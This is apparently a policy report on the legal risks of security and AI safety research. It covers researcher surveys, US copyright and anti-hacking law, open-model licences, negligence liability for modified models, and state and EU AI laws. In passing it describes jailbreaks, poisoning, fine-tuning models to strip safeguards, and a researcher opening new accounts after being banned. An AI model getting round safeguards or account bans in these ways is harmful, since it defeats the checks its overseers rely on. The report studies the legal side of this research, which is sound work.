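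Having their own lawyer seemed to help researchers a great deal. Participants who hired one were mostly positive about it, and one lawyer said that vendors often backed down as soon as a researcher's lawyer got involved. If that is typical, many threats are bluffs that do little harm to researchers with lawyers but could end the projects of those who can't get one.

### Many people carry on

A more recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Dissent Doe and Whittaker, 2026), suggests that researchers are harder to intimidate. In it, 90 security researchers and 22 journalists answered questions about threats from companies, governments and criminals. Dissent Doe is the pseudonym of the person who runs the news site DataBreaches.net, and Zack Whittaker writes a security newsletter. They call it the first survey to measure how often security researchers receive legal threats, although Gamero-Garrido and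 colleagues had measured this nine years earlier.

About half of the respondents had received a legal threat. The report also gives a figure of 69%, which fits the other numbers only if it excludes people who had never received a threat of any kind. Among those who had received a legal threat, 63% had never retracted or changed their work.

This is good evidence that a lawyer's letter doesn't usually silence people, but much weaker evidence about research that never happens. People can retract only work that already exists, and someone who avoids litigious companies may never receive a letter. In answer to another question, 44% of all respondents, including some who had never been threatened, said that fear of threats had affected their work. But that question covered threats from criminals as well as lawyers, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of legal risk alone.

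The sample was also full of survivors, since 62% of the researchers had at least seven years' experience.

Some researchers who backed down from legal threats said they had no employer or lawyer to defend them. Others said their employer didn't want a fight and made the decision for them. One researcher who delayed publication said that their company "didn't want to deal with legal intimidation". An employer can thus help a researcher withstand a legal threat, but can also make it harder for them to defy it.

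Self-employed and unpaid researchers were about as likely as employed ones to have consulted a lawyer after a threat. This is some evidence against the cost model, in which hobbyists struggle to pay for advice. But only about 28 researchers were self-employed or unpaid, and perhaps half of them had received a legal threat, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference. The survey also didn't record what the lawyers charged.

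### Three changes to US law

If legal risk keeps people out of security research, reducing the risk should bring some of them in. Since 2015, the United States has reduced it at least three times.

By 2015, Section 1201 of the DMCA already contained permanent exceptions for security testing, encryption research and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions). At a hearing that year on DMCA exemptions, Blake Reid of the University of Colorado's technology law clinic argued that these exceptions didn't give researchers enough certainty in advance. According to Tushnet's notes (*Library of Congress DMCA exemption hearings*, 2015), Reid pointed out that the security testing exception depends partly on what the researcher does with the information afterwards.

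US officials can also grant three-year exemptions. In October 2015 they granted one for "good-faith security research", so that researchers no longer needed the owner's permission to get around a technical lock. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption Is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) lists what it covered: consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and medical devices that no patient was using. Researchers could start on voting machines at once but had to wait a year for everything else.

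The exemption also required researchers to obey every other law. Someone who broke the CFAA could lose their DMCA protection too, and face penalties under both laws for one act. Rapid7, a security company that had lobbied for the exemption, wanted the condition removed. But its *Copyright Office Calls for New Cybersecurity Researcher Protections* (2017) reports that the Copyright Office found it unclear whether the condition was impeding legitimate research. The 2021 version instead has a warning that the exemption is no defence against liability under other laws (quoted in Rapid7, 2021).

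The CFAA doesn't define its central phrase, "without authorization", and courts have disagreed about what it means. Center for Democracy & Technology's *The Cyber* describes several of the disputes. In *United States v. Drew*, prosecutors charged a woman who had used a fake MySpace profile to bully a teenager, arguing that breaking the site's terms of service was a crime. A jury convicted her, but the judge overturned the verdict. In *Nosal II*, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a former employee after ex-colleagues used a current employee's password to get into the company's network. The same court held in a civil case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, that a cease-and-desist letter was enough to withdraw permission to use a website.

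The Supreme Court narrowed the scope of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had looked up a licence plate for money in a database that he was allowed to use for his job. The court held that this was not a crime under the CFAA, despite his improper purpose, because a person "exceeds authorized access" only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

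Courts are still working out how the statute applies to new tools. Techdirt reported that in August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that when an AI agent accesses a computer, the law treats a person as having accessed it. The ruling leaves open which person, and the answer matters to researchers who let agents do some of their testing.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It had written earlier charging guidelines in 2014, but released them only two years later, after a legal challenge described in The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016). The guidelines can't have reassured many researchers before they were released.

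The Justice Department's 2022 policy probably changed the risk of prosecution very little. The Center for Democracy & Technology had found only one federal prosecution for security research, though it noted that nobody knew how many investigations there had been. *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging Cases* (Marañon, 2022) quotes Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, as saying the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting such work. *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, likewise treats the policy as formalizing a longstanding informal position. If the policy brought anyone into the field, it probably did so by correcting an exaggerated fear of prosecution.

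It also does not affect private lawsuits or state law. In 2024 the city of Columbus, Ohio, sued Connor Goodwolf, a researcher who had told a local news station what criminals had stolen from the city's computers. The city's claims included negligence and invasion of privacy, and it obtained a restraining order.

Some lawyers think the legal situation has improved. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) describes the risks under the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service as better understood than before, and in some respects much lower. The researchers Park and Thomas interviewed were less confident. Many of the improvements rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance, and the researchers weren't sure they would last.

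### Did more people take part afterwards?

Nobody appears to have measured whether more people, or different people, took up security research after any of these three changes. As recently as July 2026, Pisaniello and colleagues wrote that there was little empirical evidence about the practical effects of legal risk.

The existing surveys can't show whether legal threats have become more common. In the 2017 study, 22% of respondents had received legal threats, compared with half in 2026, but the two surveys recruited people differently. The first went to people on mailing lists and didn't advertise its legal focus, while the second asked for volunteers to describe threats and included journalists.

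*Research Threats*, an archive that disclose.io maintains, is the nearest thing to a series over time. In July 2026 it listed 75 incidents from around the world, of which 29 date from 2010 to 2015, 17 from 2016 to 2021, and eight from 2022 onwards. The listed incidents fell from about five a year to three and then two, which is at least consistent with the law becoming less threatening.

The archive's count of legal threats supports only weak conclusions. It includes arrests and lawsuits in countries where American reforms have no effect, and only incidents that somebody made public and a volunteer wrote up. About 59 people in Dissent Doe and Whittaker's survey alone said they had received a legal threat, so the archive must miss most threats. A fall in the count could mean that companies are sending fewer threats, that researchers are keeping quiet about them, or that the volunteers have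 less time. Even a complete count wouldn't show how many people were doing research.

The staggered start of the 2015 exemption allows a better test of whether legal risk keeps researchers out. The exemption let researchers test voting machines a year before cars, and it did not cover aircraft. Someone could use conference programmes and published reports of flaws to count the first-time authors and independent researchers working on each kind of product before and after each start date. If legal risk had been keeping people out, their numbers should have risen first for voting machines and a year later for cars, with no similar rise for aircraft.

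The comparison would be imperfect because the 2016 presidential campaign ran through the exemption's first year, which gave researchers another reason to study voting machines. Bug bounties were also spreading, and they attract newcomers whether or not the law changes.

Britain might serve as the comparison for *Van Buren* and the 2022 policy, since its government only committed to revising the Computer Misuse Act in late 2025. If independent researchers became more active after 2021 in the United States but not in Britain, the legal changes would be a plausible cause. Such a study should count researchers rather than flaws. *Above the Parapets* notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alone had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, so the number of flaws people report is now a poor measure of how many people are looking.

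## Legal risks when the model runs on the researcher's own machine

Much of the legal trouble in computer security starts when researchers connect to somebody else's computer or get around a lock on their software. A researcher who downloads an open model usually does neither, because the developer has put the file online for people to take, without a lock.

The survey figures from computer security, such as the 38% of researchers who had avoided a target for legal reasons, therefore probably overstate the risk of testing a downloaded model in private. They may better reflect the risk of publishing the results.

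### Access and account bans

In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) worked out which attacks on an AI system might violate the CFAA, the US anti-hacking law. They imagined a company that sells image recognition over the internet, under terms of service based on Google's, and a paying customer who attacks the service in eight ways.

At the time, federal appeals courts disagreed about the law. Four read it broadly and held that a customer could break it by using a computer for a purpose the terms prohibited. Three others read it narrowly and held that the customer also had to get past a technical barrier. Fooling the system with a doctored image was probably legal under both readings. Copying the model by sending it many queries, or working out what was in its training data, was possibly illegal under the broad reading and legal under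 the narrow one.

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and it mostly did in *Van Buren* the following year. The Court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits. On the narrow reading, six of the eight attacks do not count as unauthorized access.

But the CFAA also prohibits deliberately damaging a computer, and Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that two of those six attacks would probably count as damage. One was poisoning, in which users feed a system bad examples that it then learns from. The other was "reprogramming", or getting a model to do a task its owner never intended, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Their conclusion about reprogramming seems doubtful, because the service still works normally for everyone else. If it were right,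 many ordinary jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) might count as damage too.

Almost none of these legal risks apply to researchers who run the model on their own computers, because they can authorize themselves to use it. The main exception is an attack on the supply chain, such as planting malicious code in a public repository where other people download models. Researchers who rent a machine must also follow the cloud company's terms, and that company, but not the model's developer, can close their account.

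### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

The main official inquiry into legal risk for AI researchers concerned section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans getting around technical locks. The existing exemption for security research might not cover testing a model for racial bias, so in the 2024 round of exemptions a petitioner named Weiss asked for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council (HPC), which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, and a group of academics wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including toxic and sexual output.

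The Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research. NTIA, which the Office must consult, supported making the research possible. Opponents included software and entertainment groups. One opponent worried that the exemption would cover Blu-ray players, since manufacturers were putting AI into those too.

The Office refused. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the researchers had described three barriers, and section 1201 didn't apply to the ways they got around any of them:

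- **Accounts.** A password check is a genuine lock. But most district courts have held that a person who enters a valid password isn't circumventing it, even if the terms of service forbid what they do next. The same goes for someone who opens a new account after a ban.
- **Rate limits**, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. These only require users to wait, and a program that slows down to stay under the limit is complying with it.
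- **Safeguards.** A lock in the legal sense opens when someone applies information or a process with the owner's authority. Safeguards don't work like that, since a nearly endless variety of prompts will get through, and the system handles a jailbreak like any other prompt.

The Office also considered fine-tuning. It doubted that safety training could count as a lock under section 1201, partly because researchers had shown that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken that training. This is the most useful part of the decision for people who study open models, although the Office formally limited its analysis to hosted systems because the researchers had given no example of section 1201 hindering work on an open model.

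Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the Office's refusal of a proposed exemption for AI security research was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

Several supporters of the petition described the refusal as a partial win. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that a researcher threatened under section 1201 for jailbreaking a model can now point to the Office's reasoning. HackerOne took a similar view in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. Both had an interest in making the result sound good, since HackerOne had backed the petition and Harley Geiger, who co-wrote the Center's article, had argued for it at the hearing. The reasoning does help researchers, though it doesn't bind the courts.

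An exemption would have been firmer and might also have covered researchers who break encryption to study something other than security. That matters little for open models at present, but Casper and colleagues discuss "hardware locking", which ties a model to particular secure chips, as a possible step before a full release. Breaking such a lock would look much more like what section 1201 forbids.

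The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives August 24, 2026 as the deadline for petitions and December 7 for the first comments from supporters. The Office plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will review from scratch, so the security research exemption should last until October 2030. It has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its summary of the proceeding doesn't list their subjects, so it is unclear whether any of them covers AI research.

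### What the licences forbid

Opponents of the 2024 petition argued, with good reason, that if researchers were dropping projects because they feared breaking a company's terms, an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't help, because the Copyright Office can't release anyone from a contract. Most open models come with a contract or licence, and the terms vary widely.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% had a permissive licence, most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use and change the model for almost any purpose. Only 21% came with an acceptable use policy, a list of things users must not do. 15% had no explicit licence, so researchers have no written permission to use them.

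| Model | Developer | Licence | Ban on removing safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta (US) | Meta's own, with a use policy | Yes |
| Gemma 3 | Google (US) | Google's own, with a use policy | Yes, on getting around safety filters |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | Apache 2.0 | Not in the licence |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | MIT | No |

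Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally bypassing or removing its safety measures. Google's policy for Gemma forbids attempts to bypass safety filters or to deliberately make the model act against the policy. Read literally, these terms rule out much of what red-teamers do. A researcher who fine-tunes Llama 3.2 on harmful examples to see how long its safeguards last breaks Meta's policy even if the safeguards hold, because the ban covers any action meant to remove them.

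The Llama 3.2 policy also withholds rights to the image-reading models from individuals who live in the European Union and companies based there. A hobbyist in Berlin therefore has no licence to study models that hobbyists in the United States can download freely.

The Chinese models in the table have looser terms than Meta's and Google's. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found no mention of it in the models' licences or documentation. They argue that the Apache licence, which grants broad rights without conditions on use, would often override such a policy anyway. They also say that DeepSeek releases its main models under its own licence, which lists forbidden uses. That was true of the original V3, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025.

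A developer's nationality doesn't reliably show how restrictive its licence is, though, since the licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss is as permissive as Qwen's. A researcher who modifies a model is also bound by the licence of any model it was built on. DeepSeek made some of its smaller R1 models by training Llama models on R1's answers, so Meta's licence applies to those too.

Casper and colleagues report that many open developers want to help researchers, and that some take part in bounty programmes. They add, however, that some major open developers don't consistently offer safe harbors, and that some use legal language or technical obstacles against good-faith safety tests. They make this criticism in one sentence, without naming any developers, and rely on a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues that is mostly about terms of service and account suspensions at AI companies. The Llama and Gemma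 policies fit the description, but they aren't enough evidence that most open developers have similar terms.

### Could a developer enforce them?

No developer appears to have sued a safety researcher for breaking an open model's licence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives an example of how hard these licences can be to enforce. People allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. The paper concludes that licence terms offer little practical protection once the weights are public.

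A developer that did sue would face several legal obstacles. A licence normally rests on copyright, and Chae and colleagues think a model's weights probably don't qualify for copyright, because US law protects only what a human author creates. No court has settled the question. If the weights have no copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law and show that the user agreed to the terms. American courts are sceptical that users have agreed to terms that a website merely links to. A person who clicked "accept" before downloading Llama would have a weaker defence than one who got a copy from somebody else.

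The developer also has to find out about the breach, and in practice will only if the researcher publishes something. Safety research may make detection easier. Casper and colleagues note that the methods used to trace a modified model back to its parent could also help developers enforce their licences.

All of this suggests that a lawsuit is unlikely, but the terms may still have an effect. A university lawyer who reads "you may not remove safety measures" may well tell a professor to use a different model, while a hobbyist may never read the licence. If so, use policies would restrain academics more than hobbyists, the reverse of the pattern in computer security, though nobody seems to have tested this.

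Chae and colleagues want developers to replace permissive licences with new ones that make use policies binding. That might help against people who misuse models. Without an exception for safety research, it would also turn a weak legal risk into a stronger one for anybody who tests safeguards.

### Copyright, defamation and hosting sites

Some other legal risks remain when researchers run a model on their own machines. Models sometimes reproduce text or images from their training data, and the copyright owners never agreed to the developer's licence. A researcher who gets a model to produce pages of a novel and posts them as proof could face a copyright claim from the publisher. Describing the result or printing a short extract is safer.

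Defamation law applies to what a researcher says about a company, wherever the test took place. Truth is a defence in the United States, and findings about an open model are easier to prove because anyone can download the same weights and repeat the test. The owner of a hosted model may have changed it by the time a dispute begins. A researcher who publishes a model's false claims about a real person could also face a complaint from that person, so it makes sense to remove the name.

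Hosting sites have their own rules. Hugging Face can take down a model that violates its content policy, but Casper and colleagues say that such platforms struggle to find the offending models among the many they host. A removal is much cheaper than a lawsuit, but it could still hurt an independent researcher whose reputation depends on a public page of models.

### Three tests of one model

Suppose that three people study the same small Llama 3.2 model.

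A student might download a Llama model to a laptop, try some jailbreaks, and then fine-tune it to see how quickly the safeguards fail. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act almost certainly don't apply. This fine-tuning breaks Meta's use policy, and the jailbreaking probably does too. Meta is unlikely to notice before the thesis appears, and it would struggle to show that the experiment cost it any money. But the licence lets Meta end the student's right to use the model and require them to delete it, which would disrupt an unfinished thesis. The student could avoid Meta's terms by using Qwen3 instead.

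If a hobbyist does the same experiment and uploads the altered model, anyone can see the breach and the uploader's username. Meta can end the licence or ask the hosting site to remove the file, and the site can also act on its own under its rules. Switching to Qwen3 would avoid the breach of Meta's licence, but the site's rules would still apply. Strangers can also use the model to do harm, which raises separate questions of liability.

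A researcher who tests the model on a hosting company's servers has to follow that company's terms as well as Meta's, and permission from one doesn't cover the other. During the 2024 proceeding, HackerOne pointed out that an AI system's owner might run a programme for outside testers while the companies that deploy the system don't take part.

The host can watch the tests and suspend the researcher's account. If the researcher then opens a new one, the Copyright Office's reasoning suggests that section 1201 isn't a problem, though the Office said it wasn't endorsing the practice. The CFAA might be a problem, because after *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, opening a new account in defiance of a cease-and-desist letter would be risky.

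Of the three, only the researcher using the company's server can easily lose access partway through the work. The student faces the least legal risk, and most of the hobbyist's risk comes from uploading.

### Do independent researchers choose open models for legal reasons?

If private testing of an open model is legally safer, independent researchers might prefer it. In the cost model, the chance of legal action (*p*) and the price of legal advice (*c*) should be close to zero for someone who privately tests a permissively licensed model. An academic and a hobbyist would then face almost the same legal cost, and the law would have little effect on which of them did the work.

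The best evidence for a shift towards open models comes from the paper by Longpre and colleagues. In a passage that the U.S. Copyright Office used against the petition, they wrote that independent evaluation was concentrated on Meta's models because researchers could test downloaded weights without losing an account. They know the field well and state the motive directly, but it concerns account bans rather than lawsuits, and they don't separate independent researchers, as this report defines them, from academics.

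Companies also blocked accounts belonging to two research teams, which responded differently. One team that studied jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because failed jailbreak attempts got the team's accounts suspended. The image generator Midjourney banned a co-author of an article on how the service copied film images, and he opened two more accounts and finished the work. Neither team said it had changed its plans because of the law.

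Some people say the law puts them off. Boucher, an independent tester, told the Copyright Office that the lack of a safe harbor had "a real chilling effect" on this kind of research. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited the large number of signatures on an open letter as evidence that many researchers felt the same. The signatures show that people were worried, but not that anybody dropped a project or switched to an open model.

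Researchers have good reasons to use open models besides avoiding legal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open release brings in evaluators from civil society, regulators and the research community, and lets red teams use the same tools as real attackers. Some research is impossible without the weights. A downloaded model also costs nothing per query and doesn't change halfway through a study. The choice of an open model alone therefore doesn't show whether a researcher feared a lawsuit.

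Many hobbyists haven't moved to models they can run on their own machines. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly attacked hosted chatbots, where the legal risk is higher, although few capable open models existed at the time. Hosted chatbots are easier to use, and more people care when someone breaks one, which may matter more than legal risk to a person who attacks models for fun.

Comparing models with different licences could measure the effect of the law more directly. Meta's policy forbids removing Llama 3.2's safeguards, while Qwen3's licence allows it, and both families include models small enough for a home computer. Someone could count the versions of each on Hugging Face with safeguards removed and sort the uploaders into companies, universities and individuals. If licence terms deter organisations more than hobbyists, individuals should make up a larger share of the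 uploaders for Llama than for Qwen. The comparison would need to adjust for each model's popularity with each group, and it would miss everyone who tested a model but never uploaded anything.

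## Liability for modified models, tools and published findings

Someone who uploads a modified version of Llama can't control what strangers do with it. If one of them uses it to injure somebody, that person is plainly to blame, but may be anonymous, abroad or broke. The victim's lawyer would then look for someone else to sue, such as the person who removed the safeguards, the company that trained the model or the site that hosted the file.

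In the United States, a claim against a researcher would probably be for negligence, the general law on harm caused by carelessness, which applies to both hobbyists and corporations. Newer AI statutes mostly apply to large developers. They affect researchers mainly by changing which models they can get, and less by making them liable.

### Negligence, step by step

Suppose a stranger uses a researcher's altered model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's equipment, and a patient is injured. To win compensation from the researcher, the patient would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

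Duty means the researcher was legally required to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm. American courts generally impose this duty on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury, but they are more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, conduct can still be negligent if it foreseeably enables someone else's misconduct. A researcher would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, because papers on removing safeguards usually begin with a warning about it.

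Breach means failing to take that care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by its size (L). Skipping the precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. Suppose restricting the weights to other researchers would take $500 worth of a researcher's time, and an open upload has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $1,000, so the open upload is careless.

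Those figures are invented, and P should count only the risk that the upload adds. Thousands of models without safeguards are already online. If nine in ten of the people who would misuse this model would otherwise misuse another, the upload adds only $100 of expected harm, and the $500 precaution costs more than it saves. The first person to remove the safeguards from a new and more capable model can't make that argument.

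Testing a modified model before release can also create evidence against the researcher. If the model turns out to write effective malware, the test results show that the researcher knew about the danger. Skipping the test leaves no such record, but ignorance is a poor defence because courts can hold people to what they should have known. A cautious lawyer might still advise against running the test.

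To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the release. That is hard if the attacker could have used another model, or if nobody can tell which model wrote the malware. The harm must also be closely enough connected to the release. A stranger's deliberate crime often breaks that connection, but usually not when the release was careless because of the risk of that crime.

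The patient can easily show damage, because a physical injury qualifies. A purely financial loss usually doesn't qualify when the two sides are strangers, so someone who lost their savings to an AI-written scam would have a weaker case than the patient.

Publishing a written finding carries less legal risk than releasing weights. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who had relied on its guidebook and eaten poisonous mushrooms. Publishers have less protection if they intend to help criminals, but a safety researcher can truthfully deny that intent. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to assist criminals.

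A tool that automates jailbreaks is harder to classify. The court in the mushroom case suggested in passing that software might be a product if it fails to do what its maker designed it to do, but a jailbreaking tool that helps an attacker has worked as designed.

There is no well-known case of a court making a researcher pay for harm done with weights they had altered and released. Researchers may still have been sued, since cases that settle early often leave no written decision. The closest prominent lawsuits concern hosted chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge let her argue that the chatbot app was a defective product. Unlike a hobbyist who has uploaded a file, the defendants were companies with money, and the chatbot's maker could change the service at any time.

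### Who answered for modified models under SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have made developers responsible for other people's modifications to their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

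Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become its developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing power. Otherwise, the original developer was meant to be responsible for the altered copy. A student who fine-tuned a covered model on a university's computers would have had no duties.

The definition of a derivative presumably contains a drafting mistake. It includes fine-tuned copies that stay under the limit on operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it leaves out the copy that a hobbyist alters for $50, which is by far the most common kind.

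The bill also exempted developers from liability for harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or that their release hadn't materially enabled. But they couldn't use a licence to shift their liability onto users. Only the state's Attorney General could sue under the bill. Penalties went up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, so the maximums were at least $10 million and $30 million. Under the text that passed, fines required only bodily harm, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, a lower bar than the critical harm that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote was needed in *Guide to SB 1047*.

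Developers of open models had more reason to worry about an early draft. It counted a hazardous capability even if the capability appeared only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. For an open model, that could include almost any hazardous capability a third party added through fine-tuning.

Many academics and open-source developers still objected to the later versions. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse would discourage open releases and so harm the academics who depend on them. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, a post announcing a draft federal law to override such bills, called them "de-facto bans on open research and publishing". Other academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, supported the bill. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*,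 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he was sceptical at first, after reading on Twitter that the bill would ban open-source AI, but concluded from Mowshowitz's work that people had misrepresented it.

"Ban" was too strong a word, because Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model that summer, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold. Li's argument was about later, larger models, and it is plausible for them because having to answer for every altered copy would make an open release more expensive than a hosted one.

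### State laws after the veto

California lawmakers then passed a milder bill, SB 53, which Pluribus News' *AI safety legislation approved in California* describes as a revamped version of SB 1047. Since January 2026 it has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million. It doesn't make developers pay for harm done with modified copies of their models. Unlike SB 1047, the draft of SB 53 also didn't require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

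New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research, but not independent researchers. It applied only to developers who had spent over $100 million on computing power, so the lack of an exemption would have affected few independent researchers.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has no size threshold. It forbids developing AI with the intention of, for example, inciting crime or self-harm. A developer isn't liable merely because someone else misuses the system, and people who discover their own violation through red-teaming have a defence. Safety researchers should rarely have trouble with the law.

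Congress may override some of these laws. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The research group LawAI says the draft would broadly preempt state AI laws.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties and fines but gives victims no right to compensation. It has two research exemptions. One covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Neither requires a university post, so hobbyists can use them if they can show that their work qualifies.

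The EU AI Act partly exempts open-source developers. It covers open-source AI systems only if they are high-risk, involve a banned practice or are subject to its transparency rules. Developers of open general-purpose models don't have to write the usual technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's guidelines also require the licence to be properly open. Llama's licence doesn't qualify because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta.

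Under the same guidelines, from July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

Ordinary safety research falls far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^17 operations, one five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

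### The Product Liability Directive

People in Europe can seek compensation under national negligence law and under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under it, victims must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but not that anybody was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for harm such as injury, damage to personal property or loss of personal data.

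The EU Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a modified model for free should therefore be exempt, but could still face a negligence claim. A security firm that posts the same model to attract clients may not be exempt, because supply can be commercial even when it is free. According to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from a privacy professionals' association, supplying software in exchange for personal data also sometimes counts as commercial.

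It is unclear whether model weights released on their own count as a product under the European Union's product liability directive. The directive's preamble treats software as a product but excludes information and "mere source code". A file of weights does nothing without a program to run it, so a defendant could argue that it is only information. A model packaged with such a program is much more clearly software.

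Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on the manufacturer's liability. Unless product-safety rules set a different test, a change is substantial if the manufacturer didn't foresee it in its risk assessment and it makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. A developer that has tested what malicious fine-tuning can do to its model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has foreseen the removal of safeguards, so a person who removes them might not count as a manufacturer.

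A model's licence could also affect who is liable. The rule on modifiers covers only changes outside the manufacturer's control, and a change the manufacturer consents to is within its control. The Apache licence allows any modification, whereas Meta's use policy forbids removing safeguards. Read literally, the rule could leave a company that releases a model commercially under Apache liable for someone else's dangerous version, and unable to defend itself by showing that the defect arose later. Judges may well decide that a general licence isn't consent to a particular change. Until they do, a cautious company lawyer has a reason to prefer Meta's approach, which would put more red-teamers in breach of a licence.

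Standard disclaimers don't protect the manufacturer, since a contract can't limit what an injured person may claim under the directive. A third party's part in the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either. A small European firm that builds Qwen into a product it sells would be liable for defects in both Qwen and its own code, which should make it more willing to pay for tests.

### Would the superintelligence bill reach existing models?

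The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, could affect researchers far more directly than SB 1047. Their short summary of the proposal, also titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "can easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and open models are the easiest to modify.

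The ban also covers systems with a "precursor" trait. These traits include being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which opposes the bill, says there are six such traits and that nobody may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system that displays even one. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are precursor traits under the bill.

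Under that wording, the bill would cover research on existing models unless another provision exempts it. The word "possess" is the main problem for open models, because a person who downloads weights possesses the model, while someone who tests a hosted chatbot doesn't. According to Reason, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so a researcher who found that a downloaded model could deceive people would also have documented that they possessed a banned system.

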